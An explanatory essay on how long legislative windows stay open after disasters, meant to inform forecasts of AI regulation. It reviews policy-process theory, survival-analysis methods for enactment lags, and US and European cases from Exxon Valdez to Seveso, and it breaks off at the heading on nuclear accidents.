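# How long legislative windows stay open after disasters, and what this says about AI regulation

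## What is a legislative window, and why is it expected to close?

A legislative window is the period after a disaster when a law responding to it is more likely to pass than it was before. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill is a standard example. On March 24, 1989, the tanker struck a reef in Alaska's Prince William Sound and spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil. Congress had argued over oil spill bills since the 1970s without agreeing on a comprehensive one. It passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990, and the political scientist Thomas Birkland, in *After Disaster* (1997), credits public outrage at the visible damage with ending a fourteen-year logjam.

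Disaster planners and scholars of policymaking commonly warn that legislative windows are short, and that a reformer who misses one may wait years for the next. This belief matters for artificial intelligence because a forecaster may expect strict regulation to come only after a serious accident, and then quickly or not at all. If windows have a typical length, that forecaster could use it. Whether they have one depends first on what opens a window and what is supposed to close it.

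### What opens a window

*During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) traces the term "focusing event" to John Kingdon's 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. Kingdon, an American political scientist, interviewed people who worked on health care and transportation policy to learn why some issues reached the top of the government's agenda while others sat for decades. He described three streams of activity. The problem stream holds the conditions that officials might come to see as needing action. Statistics and program evaluations draw attention to some of these slowly, while a disaster does so at once. The policy stream holds the proposals that specialists and lobbyists have drafted and argued over. The politics stream covers who holds office, what interest groups want, and how officials read the national mood.

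Each stream develops largely independently of the others. A window opens when the streams meet, so that officials are paying attention to a problem, a workable proposal exists, and politicians have both a motive and a chance to adopt it. In 1989 the problem was the oil spill, the proposals came from years of earlier bills, and public anger gave politicians much of their motive. Kingdon thought that somebody usually has to connect the streams, and he called these people policy entrepreneurs.

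Solutions therefore often come before the problems they end up solving. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) explain that attention tends to shift to another subject before anyone can work out options from scratch, and that most windows close before anyone has used them. For example, many provisions of the USA Patriot Act of 2001, perhaps most, had been on the American political right's wish list for years, according to Birkland's *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (2019). Congress passed the act before any national commission had examined how the September 11 attacks succeeded.

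Kingdon's concept of a window is broader than a legislative window. He was explaining how issues gain attention, so an election or a change of administration could open a window even if no law passed. He also defined focusing events broadly, to include disasters, a symbol that suddenly catches on (such as the CAT scanner, as a sign of runaway medical costs), and a policymaker's personal experience.

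In 1997, Birkland defined a potential focusing event narrowly enough for researchers to count such events. The event is sudden and relatively rare, it does harm or reveals possible future harm to a definable place or community, and policymakers and the public learn of it at virtually the same time. He wrote "potential" because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention an event will draw. DeLeo and colleagues, including Birkland, found that Covid-19 clearly met only the test of harm. The pandemic built up over weeks and spread across the world, and health officials knew about it before most of the public did. Such a slow event has no obvious first day, which makes it harder to measure how long a window stays open.

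### Why a window should close

The best-known reason to expect a legislative window to close is that people lose interest. Anthony Downs argued in a 1972 article about environmental politics that public attention to domestic problems runs in a cycle. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) lists its five stages. At first, a problem exists but gets little public notice. Then comes "alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm." Next, people realize what significant progress would cost. Interest then declines gradually, and after that the issue gets only occasional attention.

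News coverage follows much the same path. *Mass Shootings, Gun Control, and Short Attention Spans* (The Monkey Cage, 2012) quotes the political scientist Danny Hayes, who described how a shooting sets off an avalanche of stories and then an inevitable decline, unless new events draw reporters back. Kingdon noticed that all the mentions of aviation accidents in his interviews with transportation specialists came in 1979, after a midair collision over San Diego in late 1978 and the crash of a DC-10 in Chicago the following year. A second disaster can prolong a window or open a new one, and it is hard to tell which has happened.

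Lawmakers also have limited attention. Punctuated equilibrium theory, which Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones developed in the early 1990s, starts from the observation that leaders receive far more information than they can handle. Baumgartner and Chaqués Bonafont (2025) make a similar point in *Policymaking in times of crisis*, arguing that leaders cannot respond to problems in proportion to their importance. Leaders leave most issues to officials who follow standard procedures, often in a small circle of agencies, committees and industry groups that favors the existing arrangement, so policy barely changes for years. When an issue does reach leaders, policy can change abruptly and substantially. On this account, the window closes when another urgent issue needs the attention of the same few people.

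The theory does not require a disaster. A closed group around the Atomic Energy Commission and a single joint committee of Congress had long controlled American nuclear policy. Baumgartner and Jones found that this control had collapsed by 1974, five years before the accident at the Three Mile Island power plant, which many people remember as the turning point.

Opponents of a new law expect the window to close, so delay is their obvious tactic. Birkland describes the time after a disaster as a contest over speed. Supporters of change try to tie their proposal to the event while alarm is high, and opponents try to slow the process until the discussion has moved on to what the remedy would cost. After the *Exxon Valdez* spill, environmental groups appeared before congressional committees more often than before, and more often named particular spills. Oil industry representatives appeared less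 often, and when they came they talked about oil spills in general. The nuclear industry had been willing to testify after Three Mile Island because the accident had caused no visible damage, and it presented the accident as proof that its layers of backup systems worked.

Costs become visible with time, though perhaps too late to stop a law. Peters and Hogwood point out that Downs left the order of events unclear. Often the costs appear only after a law has passed and someone tries to carry it out. By then an agency exists, with a budget, staff and clients who will defend it.

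They tested the idea on 2,071 cases in which the US federal government created, replaced or abolished an organization between 1933 and 1982. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. In the five areas where they could compare both sides of a peak, activity was on average 66 percent higher afterward than before. This is decent evidence that a surge of attention has effects that last after it fades. The data are less useful for studying windows that last for months, because they are grouped by decade and count organizations instead of statutes.

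Finally, the calendar can close a window. A US Congress lasts two years, and any bill that has not passed by the end of it must start again. The *Exxon Valdez* ran aground less than three months into a new Congress, which left more than twenty-one months to finish a bill. The same spill in the autumn of an election year would have left weeks. Elections can also remove a bill's sponsor or the majority behind it. *Assessing and opening policy windows*, a Commons Library guide for campaigners that summarizes Kingdon, lists several reasons a window closes, including a change in key personnel, the failure of any single proposal to win agreement, and the appearance that the problem has been fixed. A weak law or a generous relief package might be enough to create that appearance.

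### How long people have said it lasts

Many people repeat the idea of a legislative window, but few have estimated how long one lasts. Landry Signé, in Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026), writes that windows close before workable solutions have enough evidence behind them, but neither Signé nor Cairney and Zahariadis give a length. Birkland (2019) writes that entrepreneurs know windows are open "for only a very short time." According to DeLeo and colleagues, the window lasts while the public and the media are focused on the disaster and the recovery from it. If that is right, a disaster with a long and public recovery should have a longer window than one whose damage people repair in a month.

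The shortest figure comes from gun policy. *Policy Streams and “Windows” of Opportunity*, a public administration textbook chapter from Maricopa Community Colleges, reports that support for new gun laws can jump by up to 20 percent after a mass shooting. It also reports, citing survey research from 2017, that public interest generally fades within a month. The one-month figure describes public interest after one kind of event in one country, on an issue where opinion had already hardened.

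Paul Kovacs, who runs Canada's Institute for Catastrophic Loss Reduction, gave a longer estimate in an interview with Gambrill (2021): "We think it's 12-18 months." He attributed it to the institute's research but did not say how it was measured. He was discussing how willing homeowners, politicians and insurers are to pay for protection against the next disaster, such as better equipment for fighting fires after an earthquake. Some of that spending does not require new laws.

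Birkland's figure has the most systematic work behind it. He studied earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and argued that the effects of an event show up in the two years after it. But he measured how much discussion of an issue grew, not when a bill became law, and he allows that the effects fade quickly for some events and play out over a much longer time for others. DeLeo and colleagues studied twenty-five years of disease policy partly because policy changes often take a decade or more to show.

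The figures of a month, about a year and two years may all be roughly right, since they describe different things. Public interest can collapse in weeks while a committee that has already begun work carries on. None of these figures comes from counting the days between a set of disasters and the laws that followed, which is the number a forecaster would want.

### Disasters that open no window

All of these estimates assume that a window opened. William Solecki and Sarah Michaels examined that assumption in 1994 by studying three regional planning bodies after two disasters in the autumn of 1989. One was a hand-picked commission of community leaders in the San Francisco Bay Area, which the Loma Prieta earthquake struck in October. The other two were a council of local governments and a single-purpose regional body in coastal South Carolina, where Hurricane Hugo had landed in September. Neither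 disaster transformed the agenda or mission of any of the three bodies.

They concluded that focusing events do not automatically open windows, and that an open window does not guarantee that anyone adopts a relevant policy. At a minimum, an organization needs a broad idea of what managing hazards involves, enough strength and flexibility to act on it, and capable entrepreneurs in the right positions. Three planning bodies are a small sample, and none of them was a legislature facing voters. Still, the earthquake and the hurricane were severe and nearby, and the organizations' job was to plan for their regions, so these were reasonable places to expect windows if they opened automatically.

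Surminski and co-authors studied New York City's climate adaptation policies after Hurricane Sandy hit in 2012 and found that whether such an event prompts action may depend heavily on earlier planning and organizational capacity. Emergency response also hinders change, because it occupies the people who would otherwise be rethinking policy. According to research that DeLeo and colleagues review, single events tend not to open windows, and experience has to accumulate first.

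School shootings get a great deal of attention from the news and Congress but do not often lead to policy change. Birkland suggests that an event can even make change less likely if it leaves little doubt about what the proposed remedy is, because opponents then resist harder and the vagueness that compromise needs is gone. He and Regina Lawrence found that when Congress did legislate on school violence, it concentrated on harsher penalties and money for security, although its members had offered a much wider range of explanations for the violence. Part of the reason is constitutional, since Congress cannot easily restrict violent entertainment and does not run schools.

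Baumgartner and Chaqués Bonafont, introducing fourteen studies of crises, go further than Solecki and Michaels and wonder whether policymaking in a crisis is so different from policymaking at any other time. Their doubt bears on whether disasters cause laws at all, which is a question for statistical tests. Even Solecki and Michaels's weaker doubt is a problem for the rules of thumb, because someone who looks only at disasters that produced laws will always find a window and be able to say how long each law took.

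### Statutes, rules, relief and treaties

How long a response takes also depends on what counts as a response. For regulation, a responding law is a statute that changes the duties of those who create a hazard or of those who oversee them. Governments also respond to disasters in several other ways, usually on a different schedule.

Relief money is often the fastest legislative response to a disaster. Members of Congress introduced the first Covid-19 spending bill on March 4, 2020, and it became law on March 6, with $8.3 billion for the emergency. Ten more pandemic laws followed by mid-August, including a $2 trillion economic package. DeLeo and colleagues judge that none of the eleven sought to change policies or institutions to prevent a similar crisis. Treating the first bill as the legislative response would therefore overstate how quickly Congress acts to prevent future pandemics.

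Agencies can sometimes act before a legislature has passed anything. The US Food and Drug Administration authorized the first coronavirus test for emergency use on February 4, 2020, a month before that first spending law. Ordinary rules take longer because American agencies usually have to publish a draft and consider comments on it. Many statutes leave their detailed requirements to such rules, so a company may face no new obligation until years after a law is signed. Shocks can also slow rule-making. Baumgartner and Chaqués Bonafont describe a study of British statutory instruments, the rules that ministers make under existing acts, from 1987 to 2022. Output fell steeply in nearly every policy area after the 2015 election and the Brexit crisis that followed.

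Governments first agree on a treaty's text, but the treaty takes effect only when enough of them have ratified it, each through its own procedure. The United States requires a two-thirds vote in the Senate. A disaster may speed up negotiations, but the public alarm it causes in one country puts little pressure on legislatures elsewhere that still have to ratify the treaty.

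## How can the length of a window be measured?

The obvious way to measure a legislative window is to count the time between a disaster and the president's signing of a law in response, because archives record both dates. They don't record when the window itself opened or closed. The count therefore depends on the choice of start and end dates, which can make the same law look like a quick or a slow response.

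### Starting and stopping the clock

The starting day is harder to choose for a data breach, which can stay secret for months, than for a plane crash, which makes the news within hours. Hackers took the personnel records of 4.2 million people from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the US government's human resources agency, on December 15, 2014, according to FCW's *The OPM breach details you haven't seen* (2015). OPM noticed the intrusion on April 15, 2015, and notified Congress on April 30 and the public on June 4, according to the House Oversight Committee's *Timeline of Key Events* (2016). The committee published its 241-page report on September 7, 2016 (Krebs on Security, 2016). The lag of any responding law is five and a half months longer if counted from the theft instead of the public notice, and fifteen months shorter if counted from the report.

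An enactment lag starts on the day the event becomes publicly known. Public alarm and news coverage, the usual explanation for why a window opens, cannot begin while the event is secret. Official reports make a worse starting point because legislatures do not always wait for them. Counting from the national commission's 2004 report on the September 11 attacks would give the Patriot Act of 2001 a negative lag.

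Choosing a start date for a slow event still takes judgment. DeLeo and colleagues say there is no clear line between a sudden event and a gradual build-up of bad statistics, and they cite the 2009 swine flu and the 2014 Ebola epidemic as outbreaks that grew fast enough to act like sudden events. For a pandemic, the reasonable choice is to start the window at the first public warning from a health authority and check how much a later date would change the result.

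The lag ends when a president or other head of state signs the first law responding to the disaster. A bill's introduction would be a poor endpoint because a single member of Congress can introduce a bill, and most bills never become law. The date a law takes effect depends on how long legislators give companies to prepare, which has little to do with how long the alarm lasted. A stronger law may follow years later, but other events will have influenced it by then.

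The crash of Colgan Air Flight 3407 is a good case for comparing these choices. On February 12, 2009, the regional airline's turboprop stalled on its approach to Buffalo, New York, and hit a house, as the FAA's *Bombardier DHC-8-400* describes. The crash killed all 49 people on board and a man in the house. Federal investigators faulted the pilots' actions and Colgan's hiring and training, according to MPR News' *Congress OKs Oberstar-sponsored overhaul of airline pilot rules* (2010).

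A House bill on pilot training appeared that July. The Congressional Record's index entry *Colgan Air, Inc* (2010) lists Senate remarks on the investigators' findings on February 2, 2010, and a Senate bill to carry out their recommendations on February 11. Pilot-safety provisions then stalled in a much larger bill to reauthorize the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Relatives of the dead kept up a vigil in Congress until members moved the provisions into a short extension of the existing law, according to Travelers United, a passenger group. The House passed the extension on July 29, the Senate passed it the next day, and President Obama signed it on August 1.

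| Clock starts | Clock stops | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Crash, February 12, 2009 | First House bill, July 2009 | 5.5 months |
| Crash | Senate bill, February 11, 2010 | 12 months |
| Crash | Final passage, July 30, 2010 | 533 days (17.5 months) |
| Crash | Signature, August 1, 2010 | 535 days (17.6 months) |
| Crash | Last provision in effect | More than 11 years |
| Investigators' findings, February 2, 2010 | Signature | 180 days (5.9 months) |

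The length of the window hardly changes here whether it ends at passage or signature, but measuring from the investigators' findings instead of the crash shortens it by two thirds. The date of introduction could be July 2009, February 2010 or the last days of July 2010, when the bill that became law first appeared. Carrying out the law took far longer than passing it. PBS's *FAA misses deadline for implementing pilot fatigue and training rules* reported that the FAA missed its deadlines for both sets of rules, and 3407 Memorial's *Ushered in Unprecedented Era of Aviation Safety* (2020) noted that airlines still had no shared database of pilots' records ten years after the signing.

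### Why a lag is not a window length

Obama signed the bill containing the new safety provisions on August 1, 2010, about eighteen months after the Buffalo crash, but that lag doesn't show how long the window lasted. The taxes that fund American airports were due to expire that day, so Congress had to pass some aviation bill by then. The bill extended the taxes to September 30 (Congressional Record, 2010). The crash led to the safety provisions, but much of their timing was due to the tax deadline. With an earlier deadline, the lag might have been a year.

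The date a law was signed also doesn't show when the window would have closed. A signing in month five is evidence that the law could pass that month, but it doesn't show whether the law could still have passed in month six, because by then nobody was trying to pass it.

A law can also pass after the window has closed, since legislatures pass some safety laws in years without disasters, and a bill that has lost the public's attention still has whatever small chance it had before the disaster. Conversely, a window can open without any law passing. Galanis (2026), in a working paper on climate policy, separates the effect of disasters on public beliefs from their effect on policy and calls the gap between them the "attention–policy translation failure."

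The length of a window cannot be estimated from a single disaster, because one outcome is not enough to tell when the chance of a law was higher than usual. An estimate requires many comparable disasters, including those that led to no law, and some idea of how often such laws pass without a disaster.

### Counting the disasters that produced no law

Researchers who start from a list of famous safety laws and work back to the disasters behind them are selecting on the dependent variable, which means choosing cases by the outcome they need to explain. Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, gave an example from economic development. Scholars had studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico, which all grew fast and kept tight control of their workers, and many concluded that controlling labor helps an economy grow. Geddes scored a much wider set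 of developing countries, including slow-growing ones, for labor repression and compared the scores with growth from 1960 to 1982. The relationship disappeared because slow-growing countries repressed labor just as often.

A list of laws can also make the typical lag between a disaster and a law look shorter than it is. People readily connect a law with a disaster from the previous year, but after ten years they may no longer make the connection, so slow responses can be missing from the list along with the failures.

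Studies of how laws spread between governments have a similar problem. Mallinson and Jansa (2025), in *When Is the Right Time to Do a Policy Diffusion Study?*, describe a "pro-innovation bias" that arises because most studies sample policies that many American states adopted. Birkland concedes that research on focusing events may have the same weakness, since scholars tend to pick policy areas where disasters are common.

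The remedy is to choose the events first, by a rule that ignores what legislatures did next, such as every oil spill above a certain size. *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) covers 85 countries, whether or not they had reformed. Countries with more frequent or more severe natural disasters generally did not report greater improvement in their policies for reducing disaster risk. The finding is weaker because the countries graded their own progress, but it is still very different from what a list of laws would suggest.

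### Deciding which event a law responds to

A law that follows closely after a disaster may still have other causes. Fra.Paleo (2019), in *Timescape of disaster risk governance in contemporary Japan*, identified 241 major disasters in Japan between 1946 and 2016, with a median gap of 62.5 days between them. With disasters that frequent, a law passed on a random day would usually follow a recent one. Government white papers link every change in disaster law to a particular event, but Fra.Paleo found no clear association between major disasters and legal change. The 1948 Fukui earthquake killed 3,769 people and had no appreciable effect on regulation, whereas the 1999 accident at the Tokaimura nuclear plant killed fewer than ten and Japan passed a law on nuclear emergencies the same year.

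Several events can also contribute to one law. MPR News pointed out that the six most recent fatal airline accidents in the United States had all involved regional carriers, so earlier crashes may have helped make the case for the law that followed the Buffalo crash. Birkland makes a similar point about aviation security after September 11. Specialists already knew that attackers might rush a cockpit, and most of the measures Congress took up had been under discussion for years, partly because of the Lockerbie bombing and the 1996 crash of TWA Flight 800. Counting only from September 11 attributes the results of that earlier work to the attacks.

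A workable rule is to link a law to an event when the law's text, sponsors or committee report names the event and the law changes duties connected with that hazard. If the record names two events, the lag between event and law can be calculated from each. The rule will include some laws that would have passed anyway, because sponsors have an incentive to mention a recent disaster. Only a comparison with periods without disasters can show how many.

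### Including the events still waiting for a law

Some patients are still alive when a medical study ends, so researchers don't know how long those patients will survive. Satagopan, Ben-Porat and colleagues (2004), in *A note on competing risks in survival data analysis*, explain that researchers record two facts about each patient, how long they followed the patient and whether the event of interest had happened by then. Researchers can record the same two facts about a disaster, with the passage of a law as the event of interest.

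In an invented example, four of six disasters led to laws, after 5, 9, 17 and 26 months. The other two had produced no law when observation ended, one after 12 months and one after 36. Statisticians call these two cases censored because their lags are unknown but must be longer than the time observed.

The median lag of the four laws is 13 months, halfway between 9 and 17. This figure leaves out the two events that were still waiting for a law, one of which had already waited longer than any of the four. The Kaplan-Meier method uses each event for as long as anyone observed it. For each month in which a law passed, the researcher counts the risk set, which is the events still under observation and without a law just before that month. The researcher then calculates the fraction of the risk set that got through the month without a law, and keeps a running product of these fractions.

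| Month | What happened | Risk set | Fraction left without a law | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Law | 6 | 5/6 | 83% |
| 9 | Law | 5 | 4/5 | 67% |
| 12 | Observation ended | 4 | No change | 67% |
| 17 | Law | 3 | 2/3 | 44% |
| 26 | Law | 2 | 1/2 | 22% |
| 36 | Observation ended | 1 | No change | 22% |

The last column, plotted against time, is the survival curve. It stays level at month 12 because no law passed then, but the risk set shrinks, so each later law lowers the curve more. The estimated chance of a law by month 26 is 78 percent (100 minus 22). The median is month 17, when the curve first reaches 50 percent or lower.

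The 78 percent can also be calculated by counting laws. Four of the six events had a law by month 26. The method assumes that the event last observed at month 12 was as likely to have a law by month 26 as the three observed for longer, two of which did. It therefore counts that event as two thirds of a law, which gives 4.67 out of 6, or 78 percent.

### When a bill is dead

The assumption behind that two thirds is reasonable if observation ended at month 12 for an unrelated reason, such as the event being recent. It is wrong if the legislature had voted the bill down for good. *Pitfalls in time-to-event analysis of registry data* explains that the event of interest may still happen after censoring but can never happen after a competing event. Satagopan and colleagues give an example from a study of blood cancer in people with a rare inherited anemia. Researchers last saw one patient alive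 and free of cancer at 509 months, while another died without the cancer at 522 months. The ordinary Kaplan-Meier calculation treats both the same way, although only the living patient could still develop the disease.

Abandonment is the competing event for a law. Satagopan and colleagues describe a two-step calculation. The researcher first calculates a survival curve that counts both laws and abandonments as endings, which gives the share of events still undecided at each point. Then, for each month with a law, the researcher multiplies the share undecided just before that month by the fraction of the risk set that got a law during it, and adds up the results.

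| Month | What happened | Undecided just before | Fraction getting a law | Added chance of a law | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Law | 100% | 1/6 | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| 9 | Law | 83.3% | 1/5 | 16.7% | 33.3% |
| 12 | Abandoned | 66.7% | 0 | 0 | 33.3% |
| 17 | Law | 50% | 1/3 | 16.7% | 50% |
| 26 | Law | 33.3% | 1/2 | 16.7% | 66.7% |

The chance of a law by month 26 is now 67 percent, or four out of six, because every event has a known outcome up to that month. The calculation is more useful when some cases have been abandoned and others are too recent to have a known outcome. Skipping it can cause noticeable errors in real data. In *Competing Risks and Their Impact on Treatment Efficacy Assessment*, a study of 73 patients with brain tumors, the Kaplan-Meier method overestimated by 9 percent how often treated tumors had come back at 24 months.

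Unlike a death, a bill's failure in one Congress can be reversed in a later one, perhaps after a second disaster. Mallinson and Jansa discuss statistical models that estimate which governments will never adopt a policy, and they warn that some of those governments may adopt it later when the politics change. If the abandoned bill in the invented data came back and passed before month 26, the share would be five out of six, or 83 percent. The share therefore ranges from 67 to 83 percent, depending on how that one bill is classified.

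This problem is common with small samples. Mallinson and Jansa studied 83 policies, each adopted by at least 42 states, and re-estimated the same model with each added year of adoptions. The estimated influence of neighboring states changed substantially until about 20 states had adopted a policy, and few kinds of disaster have produced that many laws.

### What a fixed window would look like

A fixed window and a gradual fade differ in how the hazard, the chance that a law passes in a given month if none has passed yet, changes over time. Suppose a stalled bill ordinarily has a 0.5 percent chance of passing each month. With a fixed window, a disaster might raise that chance to 5 percent for 18 months, after which it drops straight back to 0.5 percent. With a gradual fade, the chance might start at 10 percent and shrink by a tenth of its value each month until it is back to 0.5 percent.

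| Months since the event | No law yet, fixed window | No law yet, gradual fade |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 74% | 61% |
| 12 | 54% | 48% |
| 18 | 40% | 42% |
| 36 | 36% | 36% |

The fixed window gives a survival curve that falls steadily, bends sharply at month 18 and then runs almost flat. The fade's curve drops quickly at first and levels off with no bend. After three years the two curves are the same to the nearest percentage point. Their widest gap in the table is 13 points, at month 6. In a set of six disasters, a single law moves the curve by at least 17 points, which is more than that gap.

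A window that closes gradually also has no natural length. In this example, the monthly chance stays above 2 percent for 16 months, above 1 percent for 22, and above the ordinary level for 29. Any of these could serve as the window's length, so two researchers with the same data could report lengths more than a year apart.

Some windows close abruptly when a Congress ends. Because disasters happen at different points in a Congress, these windows close at different numbers of months after the event, so a curve that pools them will slope gently, as if each window had closed gradually. To distinguish the two patterns, a researcher would have to record how much of the legislature's term was left when each disaster happened.

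## How long did laws take after oil spills, chemical leaks, nuclear accidents and mine disasters?

The laws that followed these accidents took from five months to almost six years, and some accidents led to no law. The law journal article *The Oil Pollution Act of 1990* describes an old pattern in which an environmental crisis prompts Congress to act, and cites Love Canal, Bhopal and the *Exxon Valdez*. Congress passed laws after all three, so these examples can't show how often a crisis leads to no law. In April 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine killed 29 people, and fifteen days later the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded, causing an oil spill almost nineteen times as large as that of the *Exxon Valdez*. Congress did not pass the main safety bill that followed either accident.

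### Oil spills

The bill that became the Oil Pollution Act was fourteen years old when the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground. After two large spills in the late 1960s, Congress had made spillers liable for cleanup costs up to a fixed limit. The Ford administration proposed a fuller system in 1975, and a House committee turned it into a bill with a fund, financed by the oil industry, to compensate victims when the spiller's liability ran out. Jones (1989), who later chaired the committee, recounts in *Oil Spill Compensation and Liability Legislation* that it approved a version in every Congress from then on, and that the full House passed a version in five of those Congresses.

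The main obstacle was preemption, or whether the federal law would replace the states' own liability laws and cleanup funds. House sponsors wanted one national system, while the Senate resisted overriding the states.

Congress had failed to pass a law after an earlier spill, even with a prepared bill. In December 1976 the tanker *Argo Merchant* grounded off Nantucket and leaked an estimated 8.5 million gallons, compared with 11 million from the *Exxon Valdez*. The House passed its bill in September 1977 by 322 to 59. The Senate passed a different one in October 1978, ten days before the end of the session. That left no time to reconcile them, and both bills died 22 months after the spill.

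The oil bill nearly became law in 1980 as part of Superfund, the hazardous waste cleanup law, but negotiators dropped it. Senate leaders promised to take it up quickly in the next Congress, but Republicans had won the Senate that November, and Jones recalls that those leaders were no longer in charge. The Reagan administration opposed the bill until May 1984. In 1986 Congress approved a tax to pay for the fund but made collection depend on passing the rest of the bill by a deadline, which it later moved to December 31, 1990.

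Jones introduced the latest version on March 16, 1989, eight days before the *Exxon Valdez* spill, according to *30 Years Ago*, a timeline from NOAA, the US ocean agency. President George H. W. Bush sent Congress his own proposal in May. In June, there were three more spills in American waters within about a day. Moorman and Stone, in *Introducing the Oil Pollution Act of 1990*, partly attribute the unanimous votes that eventually followed to these spills. The Senate passed its version in August, and the House passed its own in November by 375 to 5.

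The bill then stalled again because the two chambers disagreed about state law, joining an international compensation fund, and requiring tankers to have double hulls. Crow (1990), in *Watching Washington Fresh Spills May Prod Lawmakers*, reported that the negotiators first met on April 25, 1990, more than a year after the spill. Oil lobbyists had thought the delay was helping them, but it left time for more accidents. In June the *Mega Borg* caught fire off Texas and released 5.1 million gallons of oil. Both chambers then passed the final bill with no votes against it, and Bush signed it on August 18, 1990.

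The law came 16.8 months after the *Exxon Valdez* spill and a little over two months after the *Mega Borg* spill. It let the states keep their own liability rules, although Jones had won a committee vote in June 1989 to override them. In his signing statement, Bush regretted that the law did not put the international agreements into effect (George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, 1990). The spills seem to have made legislators willing to give up positions they had held for more than a decade.

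*Silver Linings* (Matejova 2023) argues that location helps explain why this spill led to a law and the *Argo Merchant* spill did not, because Americans saw Alaska as unspoiled wilderness. That is plausible, but other things had changed too. The tax for the fund could take effect once Congress passed a bill, and Senator George Mitchell, who had written the Senate's version, had just become majority leader. We can't tell from two spills how much each of these factors mattered.

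Congress was more active after Deepwater Horizon but passed much less legislation. The rig exploded on April 20, 2010, killing 11 workers, and the well leaked until July 15. By November, Congress had held at least 63 hearings on the spill and members had introduced more than 150 proposals, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oil Spill Legislation in the 111th Congress* (2010). The main House bill, the CLEAR Act, would have removed the limit on offshore operators' liability and broken up the agency that oversaw drilling. The bill dated from September 2009 and originally dealt mostly with how the government leases land and seabed to energy companies. Its sponsors added spill provisions after the disaster.

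Loy reported in *Petroleum News* that the House passed the bill by 209 to 193 on July 30, before investigators had finished determining the cause of the explosion. Republicans called it premature because the failed blowout preventer, the device meant to seal the well, was still on the seabed. The bill reached the Senate calendar on August 4, according to LegiScan's *US HB3534*, but never got a vote and died when that Congress adjourned in December, eight months after the explosion. The Interior Department had meanwhile split up the drilling agency by its own order and issued new well-safety rules, which made the bill look less urgent.

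Whether Congress passed a law in response depends on how strictly we apply the rule for matching laws to events. In October 2010 President Obama signed a Coast Guard bill that tightened some requirements for oil tankers. The House had passed it six months before the rig exploded, and its oil provisions mostly concerned ships, so it is better not to count it. Counting it would give a lag of 5.8 months.

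The next Congress did pass the RESTORE Act, which Obama signed on July 6, 2012. It sends 80 percent of the Clean Water Act penalties from the spill to restoration, research and economic projects around the Gulf, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Enacted and Proposed Oil Spill Legislation in the 112th Congress*. The act does not change the rules for offshore drilling. By then Republicans controlled the House, which had passed four bills in May and June 2011 to speed up or expand offshore drilling.

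### Chemical contamination and leaks

Love Canal was a neighborhood in Niagara Falls, New York, built around an old chemical dump. Residents knew of the problem before the rest of the country, so the starting date is partly a choice. On August 2, 1978, the state health commissioner declared an emergency and told pregnant women and children under two to leave. President Carter declared a federal emergency five days later, according to the Levin Center's *Portrait in Oversight Love Canal* (2022).

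Congress first reacted to Love Canal by seeking money for the site itself. Phil Cummings, the Senate aide who drafted much of Superfund, described what followed in an EPA oral history, *Phil Cummings* (2005). Committee staff collected reports of chemical spills and dumps across the country and saw a pattern. They could build on oil spill bills, some of which also covered hazardous chemicals, that Congress had been working on since at least 1974. Love Canal residents were among the witnesses at hearings in 1979. In 1980 an inventory that Congress had ordered earlier listed about 20,000 sites where companies had handled or dumped hazardous materials.

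In the autumn of 1980 the bill was still stuck, mainly over how far companies should be liable. It had also lost several leading sponsors. Senator Edmund Muskie had become secretary of state, and two other subcommittee chairmen lost elections. Republicans won the presidency and the Senate in November, and the chemical industry had expected that result and already stopped negotiating.

A small bipartisan group decided to finish the bill anyway in the weeks before the new Congress arrived. They cut the size of the fund, dropped the oil section and left out compensation for people made ill by waste, which earlier versions had included, according to *Remedies for Injuries Caused by Hazardous Waste*. Cummings remembered Senator Robert Stafford, a Republican, saying, "This is our window." The Senate then warned the House that it probably could not pass the bill a second time, so the House had to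 accept it unchanged. Carter signed it on December 11, 1980.

The lag between the Love Canal emergency and the Superfund law was 28.3 months, and Congress made most of the compromises in the last month. People tend to remember the lag as shorter. The EPA has said the law came "less than two years" after Carter's first emergency declaration, which is too short by more than four months. In 1989, Jones listed the contamination of Times Beach, Missouri, among the events that prompted Superfund, though Times Beach became national news two years after Carter signed the law.

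The United States also responded to the Bhopal disaster through Superfund. On the night of December 2, 1984, a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked a toxic gas that killed 3,800 people, according to EPA's *Superfund History*. India passed a general environmental protection law in May 1986, 17.6 months after the leak. American legislators worried about similar plants at home, and their worry grew in August 1985, when a leak from another Union Carbide plant, in West Virginia, sent at least 100 people to the hospital.

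Superfund's taxes were due to expire in September 1985, and Congress was already working on a renewal. The renewal bill came to require companies to tell the public about some of the most dangerous chemicals they held or released. An amendment from Representatives Bob Edgar and Gerry Sikorski extended this to routine emissions that could harm people over many years, as the Los Angeles Times' *The House* reported. The House adopted the amendment by 212 votes to 211 on December 10, 1985, according to the League of Conservation Voters' *Superfund*. The vote came a year after the Bhopal gas leak killed thousands of people.

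The right-to-know provisions then had to wait for the rest of the bill. *The 1985/1986 Amendments to the Comprehensive Environmental Response, Compensation, and Liability Act* (1986), a lawyer's outline from that April, attributed the delay to disagreement over how to finance the cleanup fund. President Reagan signed the bill on October 17, 1986, the day before Congress adjourned. The lag was 22.4 months, much of it due to a tax dispute unrelated to Bhopal.

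Europe took far longer after its own chemical accident. On July 10, 1976, a runaway reaction at a plant north of Milan spread a cloud containing dioxin, a highly toxic compound, over the town of Seveso and its neighbors. Officials learned about the dioxin about ten days later and then began evacuating families. The European Commission proposed a directive, a law that member states must write into their own legislation, in July 1979. The national governments adopted it on June 24, 1982, 71.5 months after the accident. The directive required companies handling large amounts of dangerous substances to identify the risks of a major accident and plan for one, and governments to make sure that people living nearby knew what to do.

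Nothing like the directive had existed at the European level, and every government had to agree to it. Later amendments came much faster, 27 months after Bhopal and 25 months after a 1986 warehouse fire in Basel poisoned the Rhine, but they still took longer than most of the American laws here.

### Nuclear accidents

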